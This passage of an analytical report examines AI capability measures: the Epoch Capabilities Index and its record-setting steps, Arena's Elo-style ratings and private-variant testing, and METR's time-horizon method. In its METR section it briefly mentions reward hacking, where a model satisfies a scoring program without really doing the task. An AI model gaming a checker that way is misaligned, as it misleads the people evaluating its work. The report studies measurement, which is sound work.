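Their first objection concerns the S-shaped curve, which determines which gains count as equal. Under the logistic equation, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark takes nearly five times as many index points as going from 50% to 60%. If we replace the curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two gains are equal. Ho and colleagues tried both and found that they predicted scores about equally well, so the scores give little reason to prefer one over the other. If every benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would establish only the order of the models, as with the relabelled scores in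 the first part of this report.

This objection alone probably doesn't remove the bend. Most reasonable curves are roughly straight in the middle, where a benchmark gives the most information, and the index covers many benchmarks whose middles lie at different levels. Changing the curve would mostly alter the gaps between neighbouring models. Comparing how well two curves fit doesn't show whether they produce the same acceleration, which would be more useful to check.

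A more serious objection is that the benchmarks changed at the same time as the models. Sceptics calculate that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones. A steep benchmark turns a small gain in capability into a large gain in score. If the index uses too low a slope for that benchmark, the small gain in capability will appear as a large one, as happened with model R in the example.

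Steeper benchmarks don't cause this error if the index estimates their slopes correctly. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how an older version of the calculation made slope estimates too low by adding a small penalty for large values. Without the penalty, sceptics find that the newer slopes are about twice as steep as the older ones, instead of 1.5 times. If twice is correct, an index based on 1.5 would overstate gains on the newer benchmarks by roughly a third, which could account for part of the bend. But to make steady growth look like a rise from 6 to 14 points a year, the index would have to estimate the newer slopes, relative to the older ones, at less than half their true value.

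Correct slopes wouldn't help if the newer benchmarks also measure different skills. Suppose reasoning models improved enormously at mathematics and programming but only a little at everything else. If most of the new benchmarks test mathematics and programming, "general capability" would gradually come to mean those two skills, and the line would bend upwards. The improvement would be real, but narrower than the index's name suggests.

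There is evidence that the tests used to define capability before the bend were partly different from those used afterwards. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rebuilt the index with four separate skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The eight benchmarks that most purely represent the last group have no scores from models released after mid-2024.

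The four-skill version also predicted held-out scores much better than a single number did, partly because it included human test-takers, who find some puzzles easy that models find hard. But only 6% of its table of scores is filled, and the researchers had to add assumptions, such as that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones, before repeated runs produced the same four skills.

### How far the cross-checks answer the objections

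Epoch AI's main defence is that the trends in different measures bend at about the same time. The mathematics index is useful here because it gives every question its own difficulty and slope, while the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item. This helps it handle a mix of questions that distinguish strongly and weakly between models. But it isn't independent of the ECI, because three of its sources, MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, are also among the benchmarks Ho and colleagues used, and only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024. A change in the tests could therefore bend both indices at the same time.

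Ho and colleagues also refitted the index 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The average yearly gain hardly changed. The median was 0.54 of their original units, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that no small group of benchmarks drives the overall trend. It is much weaker evidence about the bend, because in a random selection older models are still scored mostly on older tests and newer models on newer ones.

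They also checked whether developers had inflated the trend by training for particular tests. They compared benchmarks from 2024 or later for which at least one leading developer had published results with those for which none had. Models did better on the first group by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the average rate, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Deliberate preparation for well-known tests is therefore unlikely to explain much of the rise. The sceptics' argument doesn't depend on such preparation, however, because the range of skills that tests cover can change without anyone trying to inflate a score.

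Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software, but they can't settle the question either, because their benchmark difficulties and slopes come from the general index. They therefore rise at the same overall pace as the general index, and Epoch AI warns against using them to compare long-term progress between fields.

The best check would test models from before and after the bend on one unchanged set of tasks of widely varying difficulty. WeirdML comes close, and it shows no acceleration, as sceptics would expect if changing tests caused the bend elsewhere. Epoch AI's explanation is that recent training hasn't focused on the test's restrictive conditions. Both explanations predict a straight line on WeirdML, and it covers such a short period before reasoning models that it could easily miss a real change of pace. METR's time horizon also uses the same tasks for old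 and new models, and it does bend in 2024, although sceptics attribute that bend to how METR combined short tasks with long ones.

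## Are the steps between record models getting smaller?

The typical step from one record model to the next on the ECI is larger now than it was in 2024. The median step was 1.2 points in 2024, 2.0 in 2025 and 1.7 in 2026 up to mid-August. The average step fell from 2.7 points in 2024 to 1.8 in 2025 and 1.9 in 2026, but two unusually large steps account for most of the 2024 average.

### Seventeen records since GPT-4

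These figures come from a recount of Epoch AI's September 1, 2026 table, whose latest models date from August 13. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023. The next 54 models in the table did not beat it, and 352 days passed before Claude 3 Opus did.

| Year | Record models, with gain over the previous record | Records | Total gain | Average step | Median step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus 0.3, GPT-4 Turbo 1.1, GPT-4o 1.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.2, o1-mini 6.6, o1 6.0 | 6 | 16.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
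| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.0, o3 2.4, o3-pro 0.5, GPT-5 2.5, GPT-5 Pro 0.3, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8, GPT-5.2 Pro 2.0 | 7 | 12.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2026, to August 13 | GPT-5.3 Codex 1.2, GPT-5.4 Pro 2.3, GPT-5.5 Pro 3.2, Claude Fable 5 0.8 | 4 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of records rose by a sixth and the average step shrank by about a third, so the yearly gain fell by a quarter. Whether this is a slowdown depends on where we start counting. No model set a new record between March 2023 and February 2024, and the total for 2024 includes the catching up that followed. If we spread that total of 16.5 points over the whole period from GPT-4 to o1, growth was 9.3 points a year, slower than in 2025.

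The average for 2024 also depends on o1-mini and o1, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which supplied 12.7 of the 16.5 points. The other four records that year averaged just under one point, about half the size of the steps in 2025 and 2026. The Decoder describes the changes at the top as faster but smaller, which is accurate compared with GPT-4 or the first reasoning models, but not compared with the first half of 2024.

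The step up to GPT-4 was probably larger than any since. The table doesn't show that step directly, because it has no scores for models released before 2023. It includes a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 113, or 13 points below GPT-4. The 90% interval for that score is 105 to 118, and even 118 would be more than eight points below GPT-4.

### How the end date changes the rate for 2026

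Calculating a growth rate for an unfinished year requires choosing an end date. Records are so rare that moving this date by one day can nearly double the calculated rate.

| Measured from January 1, 2026 to | Gain (points) | Rate (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| April 22, the day before GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.5 | 11 |
| April 23, the day of GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.6 | 22 |
| June 9, the day of Claude Fable 5 | 7.4 | 17 |
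| August 13, the last day in the table | 7.4 | 12 |
| November 22 | about 18 | about 20 |

The top score of 173 in the last row comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page that compares that model with others. That score is only roughly comparable with the rest because scores shift between updates. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September table and 162 in Lee's later comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

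Depending on which of these end dates is used, 2026 can look slightly slower than 2025 or much faster. Measuring from one record to another is safer. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier rose at a rate of 15 points a year, close to the 14 points a year in Epoch AI's fitted line for reasoning models.

The nine weeks without a record after Fable 5 are weak evidence of a slowdown. By August 13, the fitted trend line had reached 164.5, two points above Fable 5's score of 162.5. But Epoch AI's 90% range for a record model on that date began at 161.2, so Fable 5's score was still consistent with the trend.

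### Steps smaller than the error in the scores

Recent scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, which is more than a typical step. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and GPT-5.5 Pro's from 159.0 to 164.9, while the step between them was 0.8 points.

In data that Epoch AI published in July 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro still led the index with a score of 161.3, and Fable 5 had 161.0. By September, re-estimated scores put Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change at the top, and says that several models' leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

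The separate intervals probably overstate the uncertainty about the step between two models, because recent models share some of the error. If the index stretches the scale too much above GPT-5's fixed score of 150, every newer model's score is too high, but their order stays the same. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, close to that fixed point, and its interval is only about one point each way. Even so, the reversal between July and September shows that steps of less than a point are unreliable.

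Changing the counting rule shows how much the results depend on these small steps. The "three-point rule" below counts a model only if it beats the last counted record by at least three points. The last column leaves out the more expensive Pro versions that OpenAI sells alongside its standard models.

| Year | All records: number × average step | Three-point rule | Without OpenAI's Pro versions |
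|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 × 2.7 | 3 × 5.5 | 6 × 2.7 |
| 2025 | 7 × 1.8 | 3 × 4.1 | 5 × 2.1 |
| 2026, to August 13 | 4 × 1.9 | 2 × 3.3 | 4 × 2.3 |

The three-point rule roughly halves the number of records and doubles the size of the steps, but hardly changes the total gain. Leaving out the Pro versions lowers the gain for 2025 from 12.4 to 10.6 points and raises the gain for 2026 from 7.4 to 9.2, because GPT-5.2 Pro reached some scores in December 2025 that other models didn't reach until 2026. Neither rule shows a clear fall in step size between 2025 and 2026. The three-point rule gives only two steps for 2026, and without the Pro versions the average step rises slightly.

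A model that sets a record on the general index may not lead in every field. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on Epoch AI's software engineering index.

### Competitors make each other's steps smaller

The size of a record step depends partly on what rival companies have released in the meantime. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by 0.8 points, but it beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best earlier model in the table, by 4.8 points. Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous record by 2.8 points and Google's previous best by 7.2.

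Suppose a company releases a model every four months, each four points better than the last, so the public frontier rises in steps of four points. If an equally fast competitor releases its models halfway between these, the frontier rises by two points every two months instead. The steps are half as large, but neither company has changed its pace, and the frontier still rises 12 points a year.

Models without a general release also affect the size of the steps. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws in April 2026, but the September table has no score for it, so the table doesn't show its jump in capability.

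### How many records would chance produce?

More entries produce more records even when nothing improves. Imagine that companies release a series of equally good models and that chance alone decides their scores. The first model sets a record automatically. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating it. The third has a one-in-three chance of being the best so far, because each of the three is equally likely to have the highest score. In general, the *k*th model sets a record with probability 1/*k*, so:

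expected records among *n* models = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58

Ten models produce 2.9 records on average, 100 produce 5.2 and 1,000 produce 7.5. Records become rare because each new model has to beat a longer list. If *N* models already exist, *n* more should add only about:

new records ≈ ln((*N* + *n*) ÷ *N*)

Epoch AI's table contains 50 models from 2023. Applying the formula to the later years gives:

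| Year | Models already in the table | New models | Records expected from chance alone | Actual records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50 | 62 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 2025 | 112 | 60 | 0.4 | 7 |
| 2026, to August 13 | 172 | 58 | 0.3 | 4 |

Chance alone would produce about one and a half records in the whole period, compared with the actual 17.

But the formula's assumptions don't hold for this table, because most of its models were never meant to set a record. For example, the best of the six Qwen2.5-Coder models scored 119 in September 2024, when the record was 137, so none of the six had a realistic chance of beating it. We can partly correct for this by counting only models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which set all 17 records. They had 11 scored models in 2023 and added 87 afterwards, which raises the expected number of records to 2.2, still far below 17.

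The formula also assumes that companies release models in random order and that the models' scores are independent. But a company can hold back a model that falls short of the best rival, which increases the share of released models that set records. Versions built on the same base model have similar strengths and weaknesses, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.

Real improvement must therefore account for most of the records. But the formula assumes no progress, so it can't show how many records steady progress would produce or how large the steps would be.

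### Why the highest score tends to be too high

A measured score is a model's true level plus an error. When we pick the highest of many scores, we tend to pick a model whose error was positive. The top score is therefore too high on average, even if the individual scores are right on average.

If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval of three points either way corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Among five equally capable models with independent errors of that size, the highest score will be 2.1 points too high on average. With ten models it will be 2.8 points too high, and with 20 models 3.4. Going from five models to ten therefore raises the top score by about 0.7 points on average, even if the models are no better.

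This bias affects the growth rate only if its size changes over time. If ten models have a realistic chance of ranking first every year, the bias overstates the frontier by about the same amount each year and the slope stays the same.

Companies can make the bias worse by choosing which results to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report the benchmarks that make their models look best. To limit this, it runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. A similar problem arises when a company tests several versions of a model privately and publishes only the best, as has happened on Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes.

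### One large advance in a hundred releases

Sceptics of capability rankings use an extreme case to show how release frequency can affect them. Suppose that every laboratory except one gives up, and the remaining laboratory has a large advance. It can release the advance as a single model at the end of the year or as 100 small upgrades during the year, ending with the same model either way. If we measure progress by counting places in the ranking, the single model moves the frontier up by one place and the upgrades move it up by 100.

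An interval scale avoids this problem only if the scores are exact. If the advance is worth 12 points, each of the 100 upgrades adds 0.12 points, which an error of a point or two would hide. Many upgrades would score below an earlier one by chance and set no record, while one with a lucky score would appear to jump ahead. The table below shows the expected results if true capability rises steadily by 12 points a year, releases are evenly spaced and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

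| Releases per year | Expected records per year | Average step | Amount by which the top score is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 36 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The calculation assumes that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which exact formulas exist. Let *g* be the growth per year, *m* the number of releases per year and *b* the width of the error curve, which is 1.4 points here. In the long run:

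records per year = *m*(1 − e^(−*g* ÷ (*m* × *b*)))

excess in the top score = *b* × ln(releases per year ÷ records per year)

More releases make the steps smaller, even though capability grows at the same pace in every row. The effect weakens as the number of releases grows. Going from 12 releases to 36 adds only one or two records a year, because most of the extra models don't set a record. Similarly, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released 25 models with ECI scores in 2024 and 37 in 2025, but the number of records rose only from six to seven.

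The last column gives a rough limit on how much of the ECI's acceleration could come from more entries. The three companies went from 11 scored models in 2023 to 37 in 2025, close to the table's change from 12 to 36, which raises the top score by about 1.2 points, or 0.6 points a year over two years. If the errors were twice as large, the effect would be 1.4 points a year. Epoch AI's two trend lines differ by eight points a year, so more entries can explain only a small part of the difference.

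These figures are only approximate, because real models differ in ability as well as in luck, and they all share some errors. The figures also leave out other ways the benchmarks could distort the trend.

### Why GPT-5 looked like a small step

Frequent releases can also make progress look slower than it is. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article published on the day GPT-5 launched, described a shift "from giant leaps to incremental gains" as a defining feature of the industry. Many people had expected GPT-5 about a year after GPT-4. OpenAI instead spent more than two years releasing models such as GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5.

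Compared with its rivals, GPT-5 was a small step. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI lists it at 86%, between Gemini 2.5 Pro at 85% and xAI's Grok 4 at 87%. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, also found that the model did not beat Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. It did advance on FrontierMath, but only in line with the existing trend.

GPT-5 scored 2.5 points higher on the ECI than the previous record holder, o3-pro, and 23.8 points higher than GPT-4. Nine other models set records between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the ten steps averaged 2.4 points. If companies had not released those nine models, the same GPT-5 would have beaten the previous record by 23.8 points.

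*New Scientist* compared GPT-5 directly with GPT-4 and still concluded that progress was slowing. When *Obsolete* asked for the evidence, the article's author pointed to MMLU and HumanEval, a programming test. *Obsolete* preferred time horizons because models were already scoring close to the maximum on both tests.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | a few points higher |
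| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| 50% time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The gain on HumanEval fell from 67 points with GPT-4 to 26 with GPT-5, but GPT-4 had left only 33% of the problems unsolved. GPT-5 failed 6.6%, so it eliminated four-fifths of the remaining failures. Harder tests left more room to improve. *Obsolete* reports that GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-5 solved 65%.

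In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, the second leap in time horizon was slightly smaller than the first but came after a shorter interval, and Epoch AI considers both consistent with the long-term trend. The benchmark results in that comparison are less informative about pace. They support the claim that both generations improved a great deal, but not that they improved equally. For each period, Epoch AI chose well-known tests on which the older model had scored poorly, then measured the gain in percentage points. That choice favours large gains in both periods, because low starting scores leave the most room for improvement. For three of the tests, Epoch AI also had no results for the original GPT-4 and used later versions, one of them from April 2024. If those versions were better than the original, the comparison understates the second leap.

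Comparing two generations also hides changes of pace between them. GPT-5 scores 23.8 ECI points higher than GPT-4. The top score rose by only 3.8 points in the first 15 months, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by the other 20 in the next 14 months, mostly from reasoning models released before GPT-5.

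## What does a gain in an Elo-style rating mean?

Elo-style ratings, named after a system for rating chess players, are based on people's preferences, so they don't require questions with known answers as most benchmarks do. Voters compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and a formula turns their choices into one number for each model. The best-known ratings of this kind come from Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Its top rating rose at about 100 points a year for most of 2025 but only about 40 a year in 2026, although the ECI shows no such slowdown.

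### From votes to ratings

If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the gap between the two ratings affects the result.

| Rating gap | Higher-rated model wins | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.16 to 1 |

The formula is a rewritten form of the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares its use for chatbots with the ranking of sports teams. The model gives each competitor a positive strength, *s*, and makes its chance of winning proportional to that strength:

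P(A beats B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

A competitor with a strength of 3 beats one with a strength of 1 three times in four. If we define a rating as 400 × log₁₀(*s*), the second formula turns into the first, and the stronger competitor is 191 points ahead.

Chess federations update ratings after each game or tournament. Arena instead fits all its ratings together, by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most likely. This lets it compare models that have never met. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, each gap is 100 points, so A should beat C 76% of the time. (The ECI's equation uses the same S-shaped curve, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.)

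The scale has no natural zero, so percentage differences between ratings are meaningless. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best American model, at 1,503, led the best Chinese one, at 1,464, by 2.7%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the lead would become 8.4% without any change in the votes. Either way, a 39-point gap means voters would be expected to choose the American model about 56% of the time.

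### Equal odds, but not equal ability

A gap of 50 points predicts the same odds of being preferred at 1,200 as at 1,500, and doubling those odds always takes about 120 points. In that sense the ratings form an interval scale. But the scale measures those odds, and a model that doubles them isn't necessarily twice as capable.

Suppose two models give equally good recipes, but one always adds the cooking time. If nine in ten voters prefer that model's answers, its rating is 382 points higher. Now suppose two other models differ only in that one can check a mathematical proof. If no voter asks about proofs, their ratings are the same.

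The odds could also change over time if voters changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Voters became harder to please. For the same pair of models, the share who said both answers were bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. This supports comparing ratings across that period, though the data end before reasoning models appeared.

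### Who votes on Arena, and on what

Any visitor to Arena can write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text ranking.

Visitors type whatever prompts they choose. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) classes about a third of them as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder. The votes also introduced two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added terms to its formula to correct for both.

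Ratings can also be corrected for style. Voters may choose an answer because it is longer or better laid out, so LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, added answer length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items to the formula. The calculation estimates how much each of these helps an answer win and removes that advantage from the ratings. For example, if a model wins as often as a 40-point lead would predict, but its longer answers account for 30 of those points, its adjusted lead is 10 points.

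This adjustment can change which model ranks first. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings until you strip away the formatting* describes an experimental Gemini model that shared first place in November 2024 but lost the lead after the adjustment. The adjustment is imperfect because a longer answer may also be more useful, and because the adjustment ignores other features, such as a flattering tone.

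Ratings also move when the pool of models changes. If the Bradley–Terry formula fitted every pair exactly, adding a new model would not change the gaps between older ones. In practice, Arena retires old models, so it compares a 2023 model with a 2026 model through a chain of models in between, each judged on the prompts voters were writing at the time. Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to pairs of models that are compared often. Stanford HAI gives the original GPT-4 a rating of 1,322 in 2023, but in November 2026 it ranked below a model rated 1,305. Its rating had fallen by at least 17 points, although its weights hadn't changed.

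### The top rating since 2023

The first two ratings below come from Stanford HAI's history of the leaderboard, the third from Powerdrill's *Best AI at the End of 2025?* (2025) and the last from Arena.

| Date | Top model | Top rating | Lead over best rival company | Gain per year since previous row | New leaders | Gain per new leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | 1,322 | – | – | – | – |
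| February 2025 | o1 | 1,405 | 5 | 47 | 7 | 12 |
| December 21, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1,490 | 13 | 100 | 7 | 12 |
| November 22, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 15 | 40 | 5 | 7 |

The table has no row for 2024 because news reports from that year use ratings without the style adjustment. On that older scale, the top rating rose from 1,314 in August (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard*, 2024) to 1,379 in December (Rifx.Online, *Google Gemini-Exp-1206*).

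The rate for 2025 depends somewhat on the starting date. Measuring from December 17, 2024, the date of the o1 version in the table, lowers it from 100 points a year to 84, which is still about twice the rate for 2026.

The counts of new leaders are estimates. They include each model that ranks above every model released before it on the November 2026 leaderboard. They leave out experimental models that Arena no longer lists, three of which held first place between November 15 and December 6, 2024, according to Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024).

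On this measure, there were fewer new leaders in 2026, and their steps were smaller. The five steps were 13 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 1 for Claude Fable 5, 3 for Claude Opus 5.5, 13 for Gemini 4 Argon and 7 for Gemini 4 Carbon. But LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* (2026) lists a 95% interval of about nine points either way for Gemini 4 Carbon, so the three smallest steps could easily be due to chance.

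Gemini 4 Carbon, the top-rated model, is about 205 points above GPT-4, which dates from March 2023. A gap of that size predicts that voters would choose it over GPT-4 about 77% of the time. Arena has published a chart with a much larger rise, from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500, but that chart averages the top five models, and the site probably had few strong models at the start.

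### Why ratings bunch together

Voters can reward a stronger model only when their questions bring out the difference. Suppose that a share *q* of prompts is hard enough to separate two models, and that the stronger one wins a share *h* of those. On all other prompts, voters choose at random. Then:

stronger model's win rate = q × h + (1 − q) ÷ 2

If the stronger model wins 90% of the hard prompts, its lead depends on how common those prompts are:

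| Share of prompts that separate the models | Win rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 382 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 20% | 58% | 56 |
| 5% | 52% | 14 |

If 5% of prompts are hard, a model that wins on all the hard ones would lead by only 17 points. As models improve, more of the questions voters usually ask become easy for every model. Unless voters ask harder questions, equal gains in ability will produce smaller and smaller gains in rating.

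LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* found that the gap between two models' ratings can depend on the type of prompt. In data from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 on general prompts and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,465, so voters had almost no preference between them. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok scored 1,440, a 105-point gap at which Opus would be expected to win 65% of the time. LMArena picked this pair because the contrast was large, but OpenAI's models also scored differently on the two types of prompt. Its GPT-5 models and later reasoning models scored 14 to 35 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the GPT-4 family scored 13 to 39 points lower. The gap between the two generations was therefore 27 to 74 points wider on expert prompts.

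Easy questions can't be the only reason Arena and the ECI disagree. They shrink the gaps between models but shouldn't reverse their order, and the two measures often rank models differently. OpenAI's o1-mini is well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI but ranked nine places lower on Arena in November 2026. GPT-5 scores about 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI but ranked 113th on Arena, behind GPT-4.5 at 96th. GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September 2026 but wasn't in Arena's top 15 in November.

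Voters in everyday chat apparently reward qualities other than the mathematics and programming skills that many benchmarks test. Arena ratings may therefore have grown more slowly in 2026 because models improved less at conversation, because conversation no longer shows how much they have improved, or both. Easy questions alone don't explain why the top rating rose faster in 2025 than before, since they should already have been slowing its growth that year.

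### Close rivals can still improve quickly

In May 2023, OpenAI's best model was 205 points ahead of Google's. Stanford HAI reports that the top four models spanned about 97 points in its previous yearly report and fewer than 25 in March 2026. That month, Anthropic's model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. The top 15 models spanned about 46 points early in 2026 and 34 in November.

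These gaps are between models at one moment, so they don't directly measure growth over time. If four companies each gained 100 points a year, they could remain 20 points apart indefinitely. A gap can also close because weaker companies speed up. Chen and colleagues calculate that a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have a 78% chance of beating a typical one from May 2023, which corresponds to a gain of about 220 points in 15 months. The top rating gained only 83 points in the 21 months to February 2025. Much of the early convergence therefore came from the rest of the field catching up, partly because weak models left the site.

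### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Companies can also test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) audited a sample of Arena's comparisons and found that Meta had tested 43 private variants, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the one for images. Companies could publish their best results and keep the weak ones private. The researchers' simulations showed that testing many variants at once could produce rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard. In one real case, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 both reached first place on March 4, 2025.

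The dispute was partly over how many points a company gains by picking its best score from many. In its reply, Arena objected that the paper's figure of 100 points or more came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. That estimate is plausible, because a 95% interval of plus or minus nine points implies a standard deviation of just under five. With that spread, the best of 50 equally good models scores about 11 points too high on average, and the best of 27 variants about 10.

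But this calculation assumes that the variants are equally good, which the researchers consider unrealistic, according to The Decoder. If the variants differ in quality, a company that picks the best one makes a gain that new votes won't remove. Arena regards this as a benefit, because it helps companies find their best model. But this selection helps measure general ability only if the variant that Arena's voters prefer is also better elsewhere.

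Meta's Llama 4 shows that a model's rating can diverge from its capability. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that differed from the public model and was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, and added the public version. In November 2026, the public version ranked 260th, below GPT-4o from May 2024.

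Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. For companies that had tested more than ten variants, it promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. In September 2025, it began to label the score of every anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough votes had arrived after release.

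The researchers had also asked Arena to keep all tested variants visible and to limit how many a company could submit at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy from April 2026, still allows multiple private variants, sets no limit on how many a company can submit at once, and removes them after testing. It does require a company that gets an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

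An advantage of about ten points from luck is small compared with the 205 points the top rating has gained since 2023, but larger than the average step between leaders in 2026. Private testing can therefore affect which company leads and how often the lead changes until enough new votes arrive, but it adds little to the long-run trend.

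## What do tests on whole tasks show?

Arena's voters compare single answers. Other tests give a model a whole task, such as repairing a program or completing a freelance project, and check the finished work. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 and now doubles about every three and a half months. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects, the best result rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Part of this growth comes from how these tests turn skill into a score.

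### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of two hours describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

METR starts with a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR timed 228 of them. Professionals typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one and four hours average to two. For 29% of tasks, METR lacked valid times and used an expert's figure instead.

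Each model then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without really doing the task. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. α measures how well the model does on one-minute tasks, and β measures how much its chances fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α ÷ β) minutes. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *p* is 80%.

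Suppose that two models both succeed on 98% of one-minute tasks (α = 4), but have slightly different slopes:

| | Slope (β) | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 37 minutes | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| Model 2 | 0.45 | 56 minutes | 7 hours 54 minutes |

Making the slope a tenth shallower nearly doubles the 50% horizon but raises the 80% horizon by only half.

Even near its 50% horizon, a model's chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if each run were an independent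 draw. Repeating runs on the same tasks therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. On tasks that involved maintaining METR's own code, outside contractors took about ten times as long as METR's staff. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer.

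### From seven months to three and a half

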